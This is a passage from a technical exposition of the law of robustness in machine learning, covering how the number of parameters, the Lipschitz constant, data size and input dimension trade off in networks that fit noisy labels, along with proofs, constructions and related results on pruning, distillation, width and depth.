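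For a family of N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), or N × exp(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless log N is at least of the order of nd/L². A family with p parameters, each limited to 1,000 possible values, contains 1,000^p functions, so log N is about 6.9p. So p must be at least of the order of nd/L², which means L must be at least of the order of √(nd/p).

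With n = 10,000, d = 100, c = 1 and L = 2, the bound for a single point is 0.0000075, and for 5,000 points it is about e^(−59,000). A family needs at least e^(59,000) functions to have a reasonable chance of containing one that fits. A family that large takes about 8,500 parameters, each with 1,000 possible values.

### Approximate fits and the noise

Real training rarely ends in an exact fit, and most labels are not pure noise. Bubeck and Sellke therefore separate the two parts of a label. Let g(x) be the average label at input x, and let z_i = y_i − g(x_i) be the noise in the i-th label. Expanding the square gives

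average of (f(x_i) − y_i)² = average of (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² − 2 × average of z_i(f(x_i) − g(x_i)) + average of z_i².

The last term is close to σ² in a large sample and the first cannot be negative, so the total can fall to σ² − ε only if the average of z_i(f(x_i) − g(x_i)) is at least about ε/2. Since g does not depend on the sample, the average of z_i g(x_i) is close to zero, and the correlation has to come from f. Bubeck and Sellke's lemma requires the average of z_i f(x_i) to be at least ε/4. The gap between ε/2 and ε/4 allows for chance deviations in the other averages, and the probability that these deviations exceed the gap is at most 2 exp(−nε²/512).

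To illustrate this correlation, suppose again that 5 per cent of ±1 labels have the wrong sign. At an input whose correct label is +1, g is 0.9, so the noise is 0.1 when the label is right and −1.9 when it is wrong. A model that outputs g has zero correlation with the noise, because the contributions from right labels (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9) and wrong labels (−0.05 × 1.9 × 0.9) cancel. A model that reproduces every label has a correlation of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.19, half of which comes from the 5 per cent of labels that are wrong.

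Isoperimetry makes such a correlation improbable for any function fixed in advance. Clipping the outputs to the range from −1 to 1 makes f no steeper and fits the labels at least as well, so one can assume that f stays within that range. Then split f into its average E f and the remainder f − E f. The constant part contributes E f times the average noise, which is close to zero. In the other part, each term z_i(f(x_i) − E f) has mean zero, because the noise averages to zero at every input, and its typical size is at most of the order of L/√d. Averaging n independent terms reduces this to L/√(nd). The probability that the average nevertheless reaches ε/8 is at most

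2 exp(−ε²nd / (6,561cL²)).

When σ is small, the terms shrink roughly in proportion to it, which is why the sharper law has ε/σ.

The dimension d enters the proof only at this step. Without isoperimetry, one would know only that f lies between −1 and 1. The average would then have a typical size of up to 1/√n, and the exponent would be of order nε². The union bound would show only that p must be at least of order nε². Peter proves this weaker result with explicit constants and credits the observation to Wu, Huang and Zhang. Families below that size are unlikely to contain any function that fits below the noise level, whether steep or flat. Isoperimetry improves the exponent by a factor of d/L², so a flat fit needs d times as many parameters as a fit of any kind.

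### From one function to p real parameters

For N functions, the union bound multiplies the last probability by N. Peter stresses that it must not multiply the others. The averages of z_i² and z_i depend on the sample and not on f, so the probability that the first is far from σ², and the probability that the second is far from zero, are each counted only once, however large the family is. If we also multiplied exp(−nε²/512) by N, the result would be small only for families with fewer than nε² parameters, up to constants. Such families can hardly fit the noise, so the theorem would be vacuous.

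A mixture of isoperimetric distributions may not be isoperimetric itself. For example, photographs of cats and photographs of airplanes might each follow an isoperimetric distribution, but a smooth function can be close to −1 on all the cats and +1 on all the airplanes. To handle mixtures, Bubeck and Sellke therefore subtract from f(x_i) the average of f over the component that x_i came from. The noise then has to cancel approximately within every component, not just overall, which limits the number of components to the order of n/log n.

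A family with real parameters is infinite, so the union bound does not apply directly. The proof therefore uses a net, a finite grid of parameter settings whose functions come close to every function in the family. In Peter's version, W is the diameter of the set of allowed parameters and J is the largest ratio of change in output to change in parameters. If the grid points are about ε/(16J) apart, every function in the family is within ε/16 of some grid function at all inputs. Switching to that grid function raises the training error by at most ε/2, so an error of at most σ² − ε becomes at most σ² − ε/2, and the argument for finite families applies. The grid contains only functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so isoperimetry applies to all of them.

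Such a grid needs at most (48WJ/ε)^p points, so log N is at most p log(48WJ/ε). If WJ/ε is one million, the logarithm is about 18, and each parameter adds about 18 to the bound. This logarithm is the source of the logarithmic factor in the law. The bound also depends on W, the limit on parameter size. Without such a limit the result can fail, as Bubeck and Sellke show with three-layer networks that have unbounded weights and violate the law.

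Peter's complete theorem reads

L ≥ (ε/512) × √(nd/(cQ)), with Q = p log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. It requires nε² to be at least 4,096 log(16/δ). For an exact fit to coin-flip labels and δ = 0.05, that means about 23,600 training points, more than the 10,000 in the example. Even for p = n, with c = 1 and a logarithm of 18, the guaranteed floor exceeds 1 only when d is above 4.7 million.

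Peter did not try to optimise the constants, and the argument for exact fits gives better ones. Even that argument guarantees only that about 8,500 parameters are necessary for L = 2 in the example, whereas the formula without constants gives nd/L² = 250,000. The proof shows how L, n, d and p scale together, but it does not give a reliable threshold for a particular data set.

### Functions that nearly reach the bound

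No better proof could raise the floor by more than constants and logarithms for families in general, because some families come that close to it. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump at every training point. Let b(r) fall in a straight line from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = 1/2, stay at 0 beyond that, and define

f(x) = y₁ b(‖x − x₁‖) + … + y_n b(‖x − x_n‖).

If all the training points are at least 1 apart, the bumps do not overlap, so the function matches every label and, for ±1 labels, has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The paper uses smooth bumps that are twice as wide, which changes only the constant. If n grows no faster than a power of d, random points on a sphere of radius 1 are all at least 1 apart with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in d.

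Specifying f takes the d coordinates and the label of each point, or n(d + 1) numbers. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is 1,010,000 parameters, so a bounded L is attainable at almost exactly the smallest size the law allows.

With fewer parameters, one can project the inputs onto a fixed subspace of p/n dimensions and place the bumps there. Storing the projected points takes about p numbers. Projection multiplies the distances between points by about √(p/(nd)), so the bumps must be narrower and L rises to the order of √(nd/p), as in the lower bound. In the example, keeping 25 of 100 dimensions cuts the storage to about 250,000 numbers and roughly halves the typical distance, so the function becomes about twice as steep. The construction fails when p is close to n, because some points would nearly coincide in a space of so few dimensions, so p has to exceed n by a logarithmic factor.

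The bump function is a poor classifier even though it has a low Lipschitz constant and fits the training set perfectly. At every training point, no perturbation shorter than 1/2 changes its prediction. But a new input is typically about 1.4 from every training point, outside all the bumps, where the score is zero and the function predicts no class.

For ReLU networks, which are more standard than sums of bumps, *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of parameters needed to fit any data set while keeping the output constant within a given radius of each training point. When the ratio of that radius to the distance between differently labelled points is small, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, but more are needed as the ratio grows. This agrees with the law in that greater robustness can require more parameters, but the bounds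 are for the worst-case data set rather than a random one.

### The law as a generalisation bound

Bubeck and Sellke also interpret their result as an improved generalisation bound, which limits how far a model's average error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. A standard way to obtain such a bound is to measure how well a family of functions can match random signs assigned to the inputs. The best match, averaged over the random signs, is called the Rademacher complexity. It bounds the gap between the two errors, up to a constant factor and a small deviation due to chance.

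For N functions with values between −1 and 1, the classical estimate of this complexity is √(2 log N / n). With log N of order p, it is of order √(p/n), which is useless once there are more parameters than data points. If all the functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most L and the inputs are isoperimetric, the argument of the proof applies with random signs in place of the noise. Apart from a term of order 1/√n for the average of f, the estimate becomes

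L × √(p/(nd)),

again without constants and logarithms. For n = 10,000, d = 100 and p = 40,000, the classical estimate is about 2 or more, although the complexity of such functions can never exceed 1. For functions with L = 1, the new estimate is 0.2.

The original form of the law, stated with ε, follows from this bound. No predictor has an expected squared error below σ², so a model with a training error of σ² − ε has a gap of at least ε between its training error and its expected error. If this gap is at most of order L√(p/(nd)), then L is at least of order ε√(nd/p).

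In this reading, a smooth model with far fewer than nd parameters cannot fit noise, so its training error is a reliable estimate of its error on new data. Beyond nd parameters, smooth interpolation becomes possible and this guarantee no longer holds. A large, smooth, interpolating model may still predict well, but this bound does not imply that it will.

### Distilled and pruned networks

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The law applies to every function that the student's architecture can represent, regardless of the teacher's size. A student with far fewer than nd parameters that fits the noisy training labels below the noise level must therefore have a large Lipschitz constant.

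But a student does not have to fit those labels. If the teacher's outputs are close to the average label g(x), the student can match them without fitting any noise, and the law then gives no lower bound on the student's Lipschitz constant. Whether distillation can produce a small, smooth model therefore depends on how much of the label noise remains in the teacher's outputs.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, report experiments in which both the student's size and the teacher's confidence mattered. They trained 60 networks for each of four architectures, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: two forms of adversarial training, and distillation from each of four robust teachers. The number of training images that all 60 networks got wrong was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for WRN-34-10,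 a much larger network. A more robust teacher often failed to produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung's explanation is that a teacher makes the student memorise noise if it is confident about images the student cannot learn robustly, but not if it is uncertain about them. They prove this for a simplified two-layer network. They did not measure Lipschitz constants, so their results are consistent with the law but do not test it.

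Pruning sets most of a network's weights to zero and keeps the rest. The mask is the list of weights to keep. If a network starts with 1,000,000 weights and keeps 50,000, it is not obvious which number to use for p, the number of parameters, because the choice of mask can help fit the data, just as the values of the weights can.

Kumar and colleagues replace p with an effective parameter count, p_eff, which is the number of weights kept times a logarithmic factor, plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data. The mutual information measures, in bits, how much the mask reveals about the data, and it is zero if the mask doesn't depend on the data. Their theorem has the same form as the original law, with a floor of order ε√(nd/p_eff).

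The proof still shows that a function that fits the data below the noise level must correlate with the noise, but it replaces the union bound over all functions with an inequality from information theory. This inequality limits how strongly a function chosen using the data can correlate with the noise, given how much information the choice contains. The resulting guarantee is weaker. It covers only the function that a particular training method returns, not every function in the family at once, and it contains an extra factor of √δ, so requiring a failure probability δ of 1 per cent makes the lower bound ten times smaller.

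Kumar and colleagues use the result to explain why good sparse subnetworks are hard to identify before training. Frankle and Carbin found that large networks contain sparse subnetworks, called "lottery tickets", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their original starting weights. Their method trains the whole network, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values and repeats. Methods that try to pick the subnetwork before any training barely do better than random pruning. Kumar and colleagues argue that a mask (the choice of which weights to keep) found through training carries much information about the data, so the network is less sparse than it looks. Trying every possible mask and keeping the best one doesn't avoid this, because the search also puts information about the data into the mask.

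The paper gives an artificial example in which a network fits the data only through the choice of mask. The network has one hidden layer with random, fixed weights and is so wide that, for each training point, some neuron's weights almost coincide with that point. Each neuron responds only to inputs very close to its own weights. A mask that keeps one such neuron per training point gives a smooth function that fits n random labels with only n nonzero weights. But picking the right neuron takes about d bits per point, so the mask contains about nd bits, and the effective parameter count is again of order nd.

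For networks of realistic size, the mask can contribute much less. There are about 2^(286,000) ways to keep 50,000 of 1,000,000 weights, so the mask holds at most 286,000 bits. The formal theorem counts each kept weight as log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε) bits, which is about 26 if WJ/ε is one million. The 50,000 weights therefore total about 1.3 million bits, and even the most informative mask raises that total by only 22 per cent and lowers the lower bound on L by about 10 per cent. The theorem thus allows trained masks an advantage but does not show that it is large. The advantage could be larger if the weights hold far less information than the upper limit of 1.3 million bits.

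The same counting argument rules out extreme pruning of smooth interpolating networks. Kumar and colleagues note that if pruning keeps only s weights, with s far below nd, the original network must have at least exp(nd/s) weights, up to constants in the exponent. If s is one-fiftieth of nd, that is on the order of 10²¹ weights.

Their experiments measured how well networks memorise, not how steep they are. In one, they gave small networks 30 random points with random labels and pruned them by different methods. At equal sparsity, networks pruned through repeated training memorised more of the points than networks pruned at the start, and the same was true on noisy versions of two image data sets. In another, they tracked a network's correlation with the label noise, which rose during each round of training and fell after each round of pruning. This supports the idea that training puts information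 about the data into the mask. Whether the resulting networks are also flatter remains open, since a higher effective count only reduces the lower bound on L.

Methods designed to keep pruned networks robust rely on the data. Of the 26 methods in the survey *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), 15 prune after training, five during it and six before it. Even those six use adversarial examples to choose which weights to remove.

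Kumar and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that train on the same data many times, as image classifiers do. Large language models usually train on each piece of text only once and do not interpolate it, so they do not meet the condition of fitting below the noise level, and neither version of the law applies to them.

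## Width, depth and the size of the weights

The universal law grew out of a narrower conjecture about the width of two-layer networks. In 2020, the year before Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj considered what they called generic data: random points on a sphere of radius 1, or Gaussian points of about that length, with coin-flip labels of +1 and −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every two-layer network of width m that fits n such points exactly satisfies

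L ≥ c√(n/m),

where c is a fixed positive number. The activation function ψ (the nonlinear function in each neuron) can be any Lipschitz function.

A two-layer network has about md parameters, so √(n/m) roughly equals √(nd/p). Bubeck and Sellke's universal law therefore implies the conjectured bound, up to logarithms, for networks whose weights do not exceed some fixed power of n and d. The conjecture allows weights of any size, but the proof of the universal law requires a limit.

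### Fitting with few neurons and fitting smoothly

A narrow network can fit the data if steepness doesn't matter. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues show in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) that about 4n/d ReLU neurons can fit any labels if no hyperplane contains more than d of the training points. Their construction extends Eric Baum's from 1988, which was for labels of 0 and 1. It takes d training points at a time and passes a hyperplane through them, as one can draw a line through any two points in the plane. Four neurons then produce a function that equals v·x in a thin slab around the hyperplane and zero elsewhere, where v is a list of d numbers. Since d equations determine d unknowns, some v gives all d points their labels. The function is very steep at the faces of the slab, because it has to fall to zero there and the slab has to be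 thin enough to miss every other training point.

With n = 10,000 and d = 100, this construction uses 400 neurons. According to the conjecture, no other choice of weights could make such a small network flat. Ignoring the constant c, it implies that L is at least 5 with 400 neurons and at least √d = 10 with n/d = 100 neurons, about the fewest that can fit the data. Keeping L bounded would take about 10,000 neurons, one for every training point and d times as many as fitting the data requires.

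One neuron per point is also enough. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj give each training point x_i the neuron 10y_i ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9). On the sphere, x_i·x is the cosine of the angle between x and x_i, so the neuron is active only within about 26 degrees of x_i, and its output at x_i is y_i. Random points in many dimensions lie nearly at right angles, so the regions where the neurons are active do not overlap, and the network has an L of at most 10.

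A second conjecture in the same paper concerns the widths in between. It holds that, for some activation function, networks of every width from about n/d to n can fit generic data with an L of order √(n/m). The paper proves this at the narrow end, for approximate fits and certain values of n, with a power as the activation function. For squares, the network is

f(x) = y₁(x₁·x)² + … + y_n(x_n·x)².

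As written, the network has n neurons. But this sum of squares is a quadratic form, so a d × d symmetric matrix describes it completely. The matrix's d eigenvectors give the same function with only d neurons. If n is somewhat below d², the function comes close to every label and has an L of order √(n/d), as conjectured.

For intermediate widths, the paper gives only a weaker construction. It assigns each neuron a group of n/m training points with the same label, and the regions where the neurons are active then overlap. The resulting L is of order (n/m) log d. For n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, n/m is 10, whereas √(n/m) is about 3.2.

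### Partial proofs and experiments

For the lower bound, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj first replaced L with an upper bound on it, ‖a‖ × ‖W‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of the list of output weights and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the first layer. Take an activation function with Lipschitz constant 1 and neurons without the added number b. If the network fits coin-flip labels, the sum of y_i f(x_i) over the training points is n. A neuron with weights of length 1 contributes at most about √n to this sum, because no single direction lines up with many random labels at once. The total weight |a₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |a_m|‖w_m‖ must therefore be at least about √n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total weight is also at most √m × ‖a‖ × ‖W‖, so

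‖a‖ × ‖W‖ ≥ √(n/m).

This has the conjectured form, but it says little about L, since the product of the layer norms can be far larger.

When n is close to d, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture for L measured over the whole input space rather than just the sphere. The output of a network of width m depends only on the m weighted sums w_i·x, so it responds to changes in the input along only m directions. The proof pairs each +1 point with a −1 point. The difference between two random points has, on average, about m/d of its squared length in any given m directions, and choosing the directions after seeing the data raises that share by at most a constant factor. Along the network's m directions, the paired points are therefore only about √(m/d) times as far apart as they are in the full space. The network must change from −1 to +1 over this shorter distance, so L must be at least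 of order √(d/m). With d = 100 and m = 4, for example, the distance shrinks to about a fifth. The argument still holds when n is much larger than d, but the bound does not grow with n and so falls short of √(n/m).

For polynomial activation functions of degree q, the proven lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/d^(q−1)). This agrees with the conjecture at a width of about d^(q−1). About that many neurons can already represent every function of this type, so wider networks add no expressive power. For pure squares, the bound is of order √(nd)/m at every width m up to d, which is higher than the conjectured √(n/m) when m < d.

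The paper also reports experiments with trained ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs and coin-flip labels. The researchers estimated L by the largest gradient at 1,000 fresh random inputs. In one experiment, n ranged from 100 to 2,000, d from about 50 to n, and m from about 10 to n. They kept the networks whose squared error was at most 0.02 and whose rounded outputs matched all the labels. Across the 906 results plotted, the largest gradient rose roughly linearly with √(n/m). In the other experiment, n was 10,000 and d ranged from 10 to 5,000. The largest gradient stayed roughly constant when m = n, but rose linearly with √d when m = 10n/d, which is 20 neurons at d = 5,000.

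The two conjectures predict these trends. However, the trends are weak evidence for the lower bound, because the bound applies to every network that fits the data and training finds only some of them. Sampling gradients at random inputs can also miss the steepest regions. For instance, in the network with one cap per training point, a new random input would almost always land outside all the caps, where the gradient is zero.

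### Bounded weights

Husain and Balle proved a bound for networks with limited weights. If the output weights have length at most A and each neuron's input weights have length at most B, every such network that fits generic data with a squared error below about 0.26 satisfies

L ≥ (c/(AB)) × √(n/m),

with a constant c below 0.01. The proof compares L with the family's Rademacher complexity, its ability to match random labels. Imagine moving all the inputs some way towards the origin. The outputs of a flat function hardly change. But the bound on the family's complexity is proportional to the length of the inputs, so after the move no function in the family can match the labels well. A function that fits the labels must therefore be steep enough to change during the move.

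Husain and Balle present this as a resolution of the conjecture for bounded weights, but the factor 1/(AB) makes the bound weak. Fitting random labels takes a total weight of order √n, and under these limits the total weight is at most AB√m. So AB must be at least of order √(n/m) for any fit to exist, and the bound on L never exceeds a constant, however narrow the network is. For n = 10,000, m = 100 and A = B = 1, the formula gives a lower bound of less than 0.1, but every exact fit has an L of at least 1 because two points on the sphere are at most 2 apart. Such a network cannot fit the labels even roughly, since its total weight is at most 10 and Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues prove that a rough fit needs at least √n/8 = 12.5. The universal law gives a much better bound for networks with limited weights, because it depends only logarithmically on the weight limit.

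### What a single large parameter can do

A law that counts parameters needs some limit on their size. Bubeck and Sellke explain this with a family of functions that has only one parameter. A finite list of functions is enough to approximate every function on the sphere that has values between −1 and 1 and a given Lipschitz constant. If the functions on the list are numbered, a single parameter a can select function number a. Some function on the list fits the data smoothly, so one parameter does what would otherwise take about nd parameters.

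The list is extremely long, so a must be able to take extremely large values. In the proof of the universal law, p parameters contribute about p log(WJ/ε) to the logarithm of the number of functions, where W is the range of the parameters and J is their greatest effect on the output. With n = 10,000 and d = 100, one parameter can replace nd = 1,000,000 parameters only if W is on the order of e^(1,000,000). If W is at most (nd)³, its logarithm is at most about 41, so each parameter can replace only a few dozen ordinary ones.

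*The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a two-layer network with an oscillating, saw-shaped activation function and unlimited weights can fit any number of generic data points to any given accuracy with a fixed number of neurons. With limits on the weights and on how close the output can get to zero, fitting the signs of n labels takes on the order of n parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. The saw-shaped construction doesn't refute the conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, because it isn't designed to keep the Lipschitz constant L small.

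The law fails for three-layer networks with unlimited weights. Bubeck and Sellke's counterexample divides the sphere into 2^d cells by the signs of the coordinates. If n is at most 2^d/100, most training points have a cell to themselves. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label the cells with +1 and −1. Each labelling gives a function that is constant within every cell except in narrow strips along the boundaries, where it changes from one value to the other. The strips are 1/(50d^(3/2)) wide, so L is at most about 100d^(3/2), and the strips together cover at most a tenth of the sphere. With high probability, one of these functions gives the correct label to at least three quarters of the training points, whereas a function chosen without looking at the labels would typically match only half.

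Bubeck and Sellke turn this list of functions into a network using the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, by which any continuous function of d variables can be built from sums and continuous functions of one variable. Each function on the list therefore becomes a two-layer network with its own activation function. They combine these activation functions into a single function σ by placing them on separate stretches of the number line, and use fixed thresholds to direct each subnetwork to its own stretch. The third layer multiplies the output of subnetwork ℓ by σ(a − ℓ), which is 1 if a = ℓ and 0 if a is the number of any other function on the list. The only adjustable parameter, a, thus selects one function.

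For d = 40, n can be as large as 11 billion. With p = 1, the law's formula then gives √(nd), or about 660,000, but L is at most about 25,000 for every function in the family. The output changes smoothly with the parameter a, so the only assumption that fails is the limit on parameter size.

The example is artificial. Bubeck and Sellke do not know how to describe σ explicitly, and they suggest looking for a similar construction with ReLU networks. The network also has more than 2^(2^d) neurons, almost all with weights fixed in advance. The example refutes a law that counts adjustable parameters regardless of their size, but does not show that a narrow three-layer network can fit data smoothly.

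### A proof for ReLU networks with arbitrary weights

The two-layer case with unlimited weights remained open until July 2026, when Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. The inputs can be uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions, or Gaussian. With high probability, every two-layer ReLU network of width m with a training error of at most σ² − ε has

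L ≥ cε × √(n / ((m + 1) log(C(m + 1)nd/ε))),

where c and C are constants. The result requires only a fit below the noise level, whereas the original conjecture was about exact fits.

The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. Ignoring the constants, for n = 10,000, d = 100, m = 100 and ε = 1, the logarithm is about 18 and the formula gives 2.3, whereas √(n/m) is 10. The formula falls to 1 at a width of about 500, which implies that a smooth fit in this example needs around n/20 neurons rather than n.

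The proof of the universal law places a grid over the parameters, which is impossible if they can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo places the grid over the functions instead. Many different sets of weights give the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and threshold while halving its output weight does not change the function, and a pair such as 1,000,000 ReLU(x) and −1,000,000 ReLU(x) cancels.

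Each ReLU neuron switches on at a hyperplane, and the function has a kink there. Shmalo first rewrites the network so that each of these hyperplanes appears only once, in a term

α ReLU(u·x − t),

where the direction u has length 1. Neurons with the same hyperplane merge into one term. Neurons that never switch within the region of interest become part of a single linear term.

By the rigidity lemma, every coefficient α then has absolute value at most 2L. Each hyperplane contains a point that lies on none of the others, since two different hyperplanes overlap only in a set of lower dimension. Near that point, every other term is linear, so crossing the hyperplane at a right angle changes the slope of the function by exactly α. The slopes before and after the crossing both lie between −L and L, so they differ by at most 2L.

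Large coefficients can still nearly cancel, but the function is then steep somewhere. For example, 10,000 ReLU(x) − 10,000 ReLU(x − 0.0001) never exceeds 1, but it rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.0001, where its slope is 10,000. Shmalo planted such nearly parallel pairs in random networks, along with pairs that cancel exactly, and the bound held in all 27 trials.

On the sphere, the lemma limits α√(1 − t²) instead of α, because a path along the surface crosses a hyperplane at a slant that increases with the hyperplane's distance from the centre. The lemma fails on a circle, where a hyperplane is a line that meets the circle in just two points. Different lines can pass through the same point, so their kinks can cancel there. Shmalo gives an example with four neurons whose coefficients can be arbitrarily large compared with L.

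Since every coefficient is limited to 2L, the rewritten network has bounded parameters, whatever the original weights were. The logarithm of the number of points in a grid over these parameters is of order md log(md(2 + L)/ε), similar to that for a network with bounded weights. The theorem then follows from the concentration argument for finite families in Bubeck and Sellke's proof.

The bound depends on width only through the number of distinct kink hyperplanes, so redundant neurons do not lower it. This also affects convolutional layers, which apply each filter, a small set of weights, at many positions in an image. Ten filters of 5 by 5 pixels, each applied at 576 positions, have only 250 weights but produce up to 5,760 hyperplanes, and the bound in Shmalo's theorem depends on the number of hyperplanes. Bubeck and Sellke count each shared weight once, so their law gives a higher lower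 bound for such a layer if the weights are bounded.

### How close networks come to the bound

Shmalo also gives an explicit smooth interpolant of width 2n. Like the construction of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, it has a separate cap for each training point, built here from the function

ρ(s) = 4 ReLU(s − 3/4) − 4 ReLU(s − 1).

The network is the sum of y_i ρ(x_i·x) over all training points. If the cosine of the angle between any two training points is at most 1/8, the caps don't overlap. At x_i the cosine x_i·x is 1, so ρ is 1 and the network outputs y_i. Within a cap, ρ rises by 4 for each unit of the cosine, but the cosine changes by at most √(1 − (3/4)²) ≈ 0.66 per unit of distance along the sphere. The slope along the surface is therefore at most about 2.65, and L is below 5 when distances are measured in a straight line. The second ReLU in each pair is never active on the sphere, where no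 cosine exceeds 1, so n neurons would compute the same function there.

This matches the lower bound up to the logarithm when m is close to n. The condition on the angles holds with high probability once d is at least a constant times log n, but the constant is large. For 10,000 random points, the required dimension is about 2,000 by a rough calculation. The narrower caps of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj would fit in 100 dimensions.

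For networks much narrower than n, Shmalo has only experimental evidence. The experiment used 192 random points on a sphere in 24 dimensions, with coin-flip labels. Shmalo trained ReLU networks to a squared error below 1/2 while penalising an upper bound on L to favour flat solutions. The final errors ranged from 0.128 for the widest network to 0.152 for the narrowest. The measured L is the largest gradient along the sphere at 6,000 random inputs and the training points.

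| Width m | Floor √(n/m) | Measured L | Measured L divided by floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.83 | 5.52 | 1.95 |
| 96 | 1.41 | 4.88 | 3.45 |
| 384 | 0.71 | 4.75 | 6.72 |

All three networks have a Lipschitz constant L above the lower bound of √(n/m). Increasing the width sixteenfold cut the bound to a quarter but lowered the measured L by only 14 per cent. Networks with a smaller L may exist, because the penalty limited a proxy for L and training stopped short of the true minimum.

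The positions of the points also limit how small L can be, whatever the width. Among 192 random points in 24 dimensions, the closest pair with opposite labels is typically about 0.8 apart, so an exact fit needs an L of at least about 2.5. These networks fitted the labels only approximately, so their L could be somewhat lower. Still, √(n/m) is probably not what limits L at the two larger widths, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether L can fall in proportion to it.

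### Open cases

No one has yet proved that two-layer networks with m far below n can reach an L of order √(n/m). The lower bound without its logarithm is also unproved for most widths. On the sphere, Shmalo removed n from the logarithm for data sets that are large compared with md² log(md), leaving a factor of order log(md). For widths only slightly below n, removing this remaining factor reduces to proving a single inequality about how well the neurons can match random labels. Shmalo tested the inequality numerically on several constructions and found no violation, but has not proved it.

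The rigidity lemma does not hold for smooth activation functions. Two tanh neurons can together compute (tanh(s + η) − tanh(s))/η. As η shrinks, this function approaches the derivative of tanh, which is nowhere steep, even though the coefficients ±1/η grow without limit. With ReLU, the same combination rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of η, so its slope of 1/η is as large as its coefficients.

For arbitrary Lipschitz activation functions, Shmalo's results cover only very narrow networks. The argument is related to one Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj used for n close to d. A network of width m with an added linear term depends on at most m + 1 directions. Projecting thousands of points onto so few dimensions puts some points with opposite labels very close together, so the function has to change quickly between them. At width one, this proves the conjecture for exact fits without a logarithmic factor,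 if n is large enough compared with d log n. The method also works at width two, and at width three if d is at least of order log(nd). It stops working once d exceeds about n/(m log(nd)), because there are then too many sets of directions to rule out. Beyond that point, the conjecture on the sphere remains open for general activation functions at widths of two or more.

### Depth

Husain and Balle drew a strong conclusion about deeper networks. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to at most B. For a network with D layers, they proved that

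L ≥ c√n / (2B)^D,

and concluded that a smooth fit requires about log n layers of constant size. With B = 1 and n = 10,000, and leaving out c, the bound falls to 1 at about seven layers.

The condition that (2B)^D be at least of order √n has more to do with fitting than with smoothness. In the proof, (2B)^D/√n is an upper bound on how well the networks can match random labels, so a network must meet the condition to fit such labels at all, whether it is smooth or steep. Either larger weights or more layers can satisfy it. Seven small layers are not sufficient for a smooth fit, however. With ten neurons per layer and 100-dimensional inputs, they have about 1,600 weights, far fewer than the 10,000 labels and the roughly 1,000,000 parameters that the universal law requires for such a fit.

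For networks with D layers and p bounded parameters, Bubeck and Sellke's law becomes

L ≥ √(nd/(Dp)),

up to constants and logarithms. The factor D comes from the grid over the parameters. A change to a weight in an early layer passes through all the later layers, and each can multiply the change by its spectral norm. If every norm can be as large as 10, the output may change by about 10^D times as much as the weight. The grid then has to be about 10^D times finer, and each parameter adds a term of about 2.3D to the logarithm of the number of functions. For a fixed number of layers, this changes only the constant, and a smooth fit still takes a number of parameters of order nd.

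Taken literally, the formula favours deep networks. Spreading the same number of parameters over 50 layers instead of 2 lowers the bound on L by a factor of 5. Bubeck and Sellke show that most of this apparent advantage disappears if training limits the layer norms. If the product of the layers' spectral norms, counting any norm below 1 as 1, is at most B̄, then log B̄ replaces D in the bound. When B̄ is 1,000, log B̄ is about 7, whatever the depth.

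B̄ is also an upper bound on L, so depth could help substantially only in networks where B̄ grows exponentially with depth while L stays small. Bubeck and Sellke know of no such construction that attains the lower bound, so the formula is not a good reason to prefer depth to width. However, B̄ is not small in ordinary networks. Khromov and Singh found a product of about 10²⁷ for ResNet50 before training. Its natural logarithm is about 62, so the refined bound is no better than the one with D = 50.

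### Measures of smoothness that do not trade off with size

The trade-off between size and smoothness depends on measuring smoothness by the steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient. In the networks with one cap per training point, the gradient is zero outside the caps, and in high dimensions the caps cover only a tiny part of the sphere.

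Another measure for two-layer networks is the Barron norm, which Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues call the total weight. It is the sum, over all neurons, of

|a| × √(‖w‖² + b²),

which adds the threshold b to the total weight used above. Fitting random labels takes a total weight of order √n at any width, because each neuron can match random labels only weakly in proportion to its weight. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues prove that networks of nearly the smallest possible size can come close to this minimum. If the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another and n is at most some power of d, about n/(dε) ReLU neurons can fit the labels with an average error of ε and a total weight of order √n, up to logarithms. Their method adds a few neurons at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain, and every addition removes a fixed share of the squared error.

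By this measure, a network can be nearly as small and nearly as smooth as possible at the same time, but not every small network is smooth. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, the minimum total weight is of order 100, while the thin-slab construction has a total weight of order n²/√d, or 10 million.

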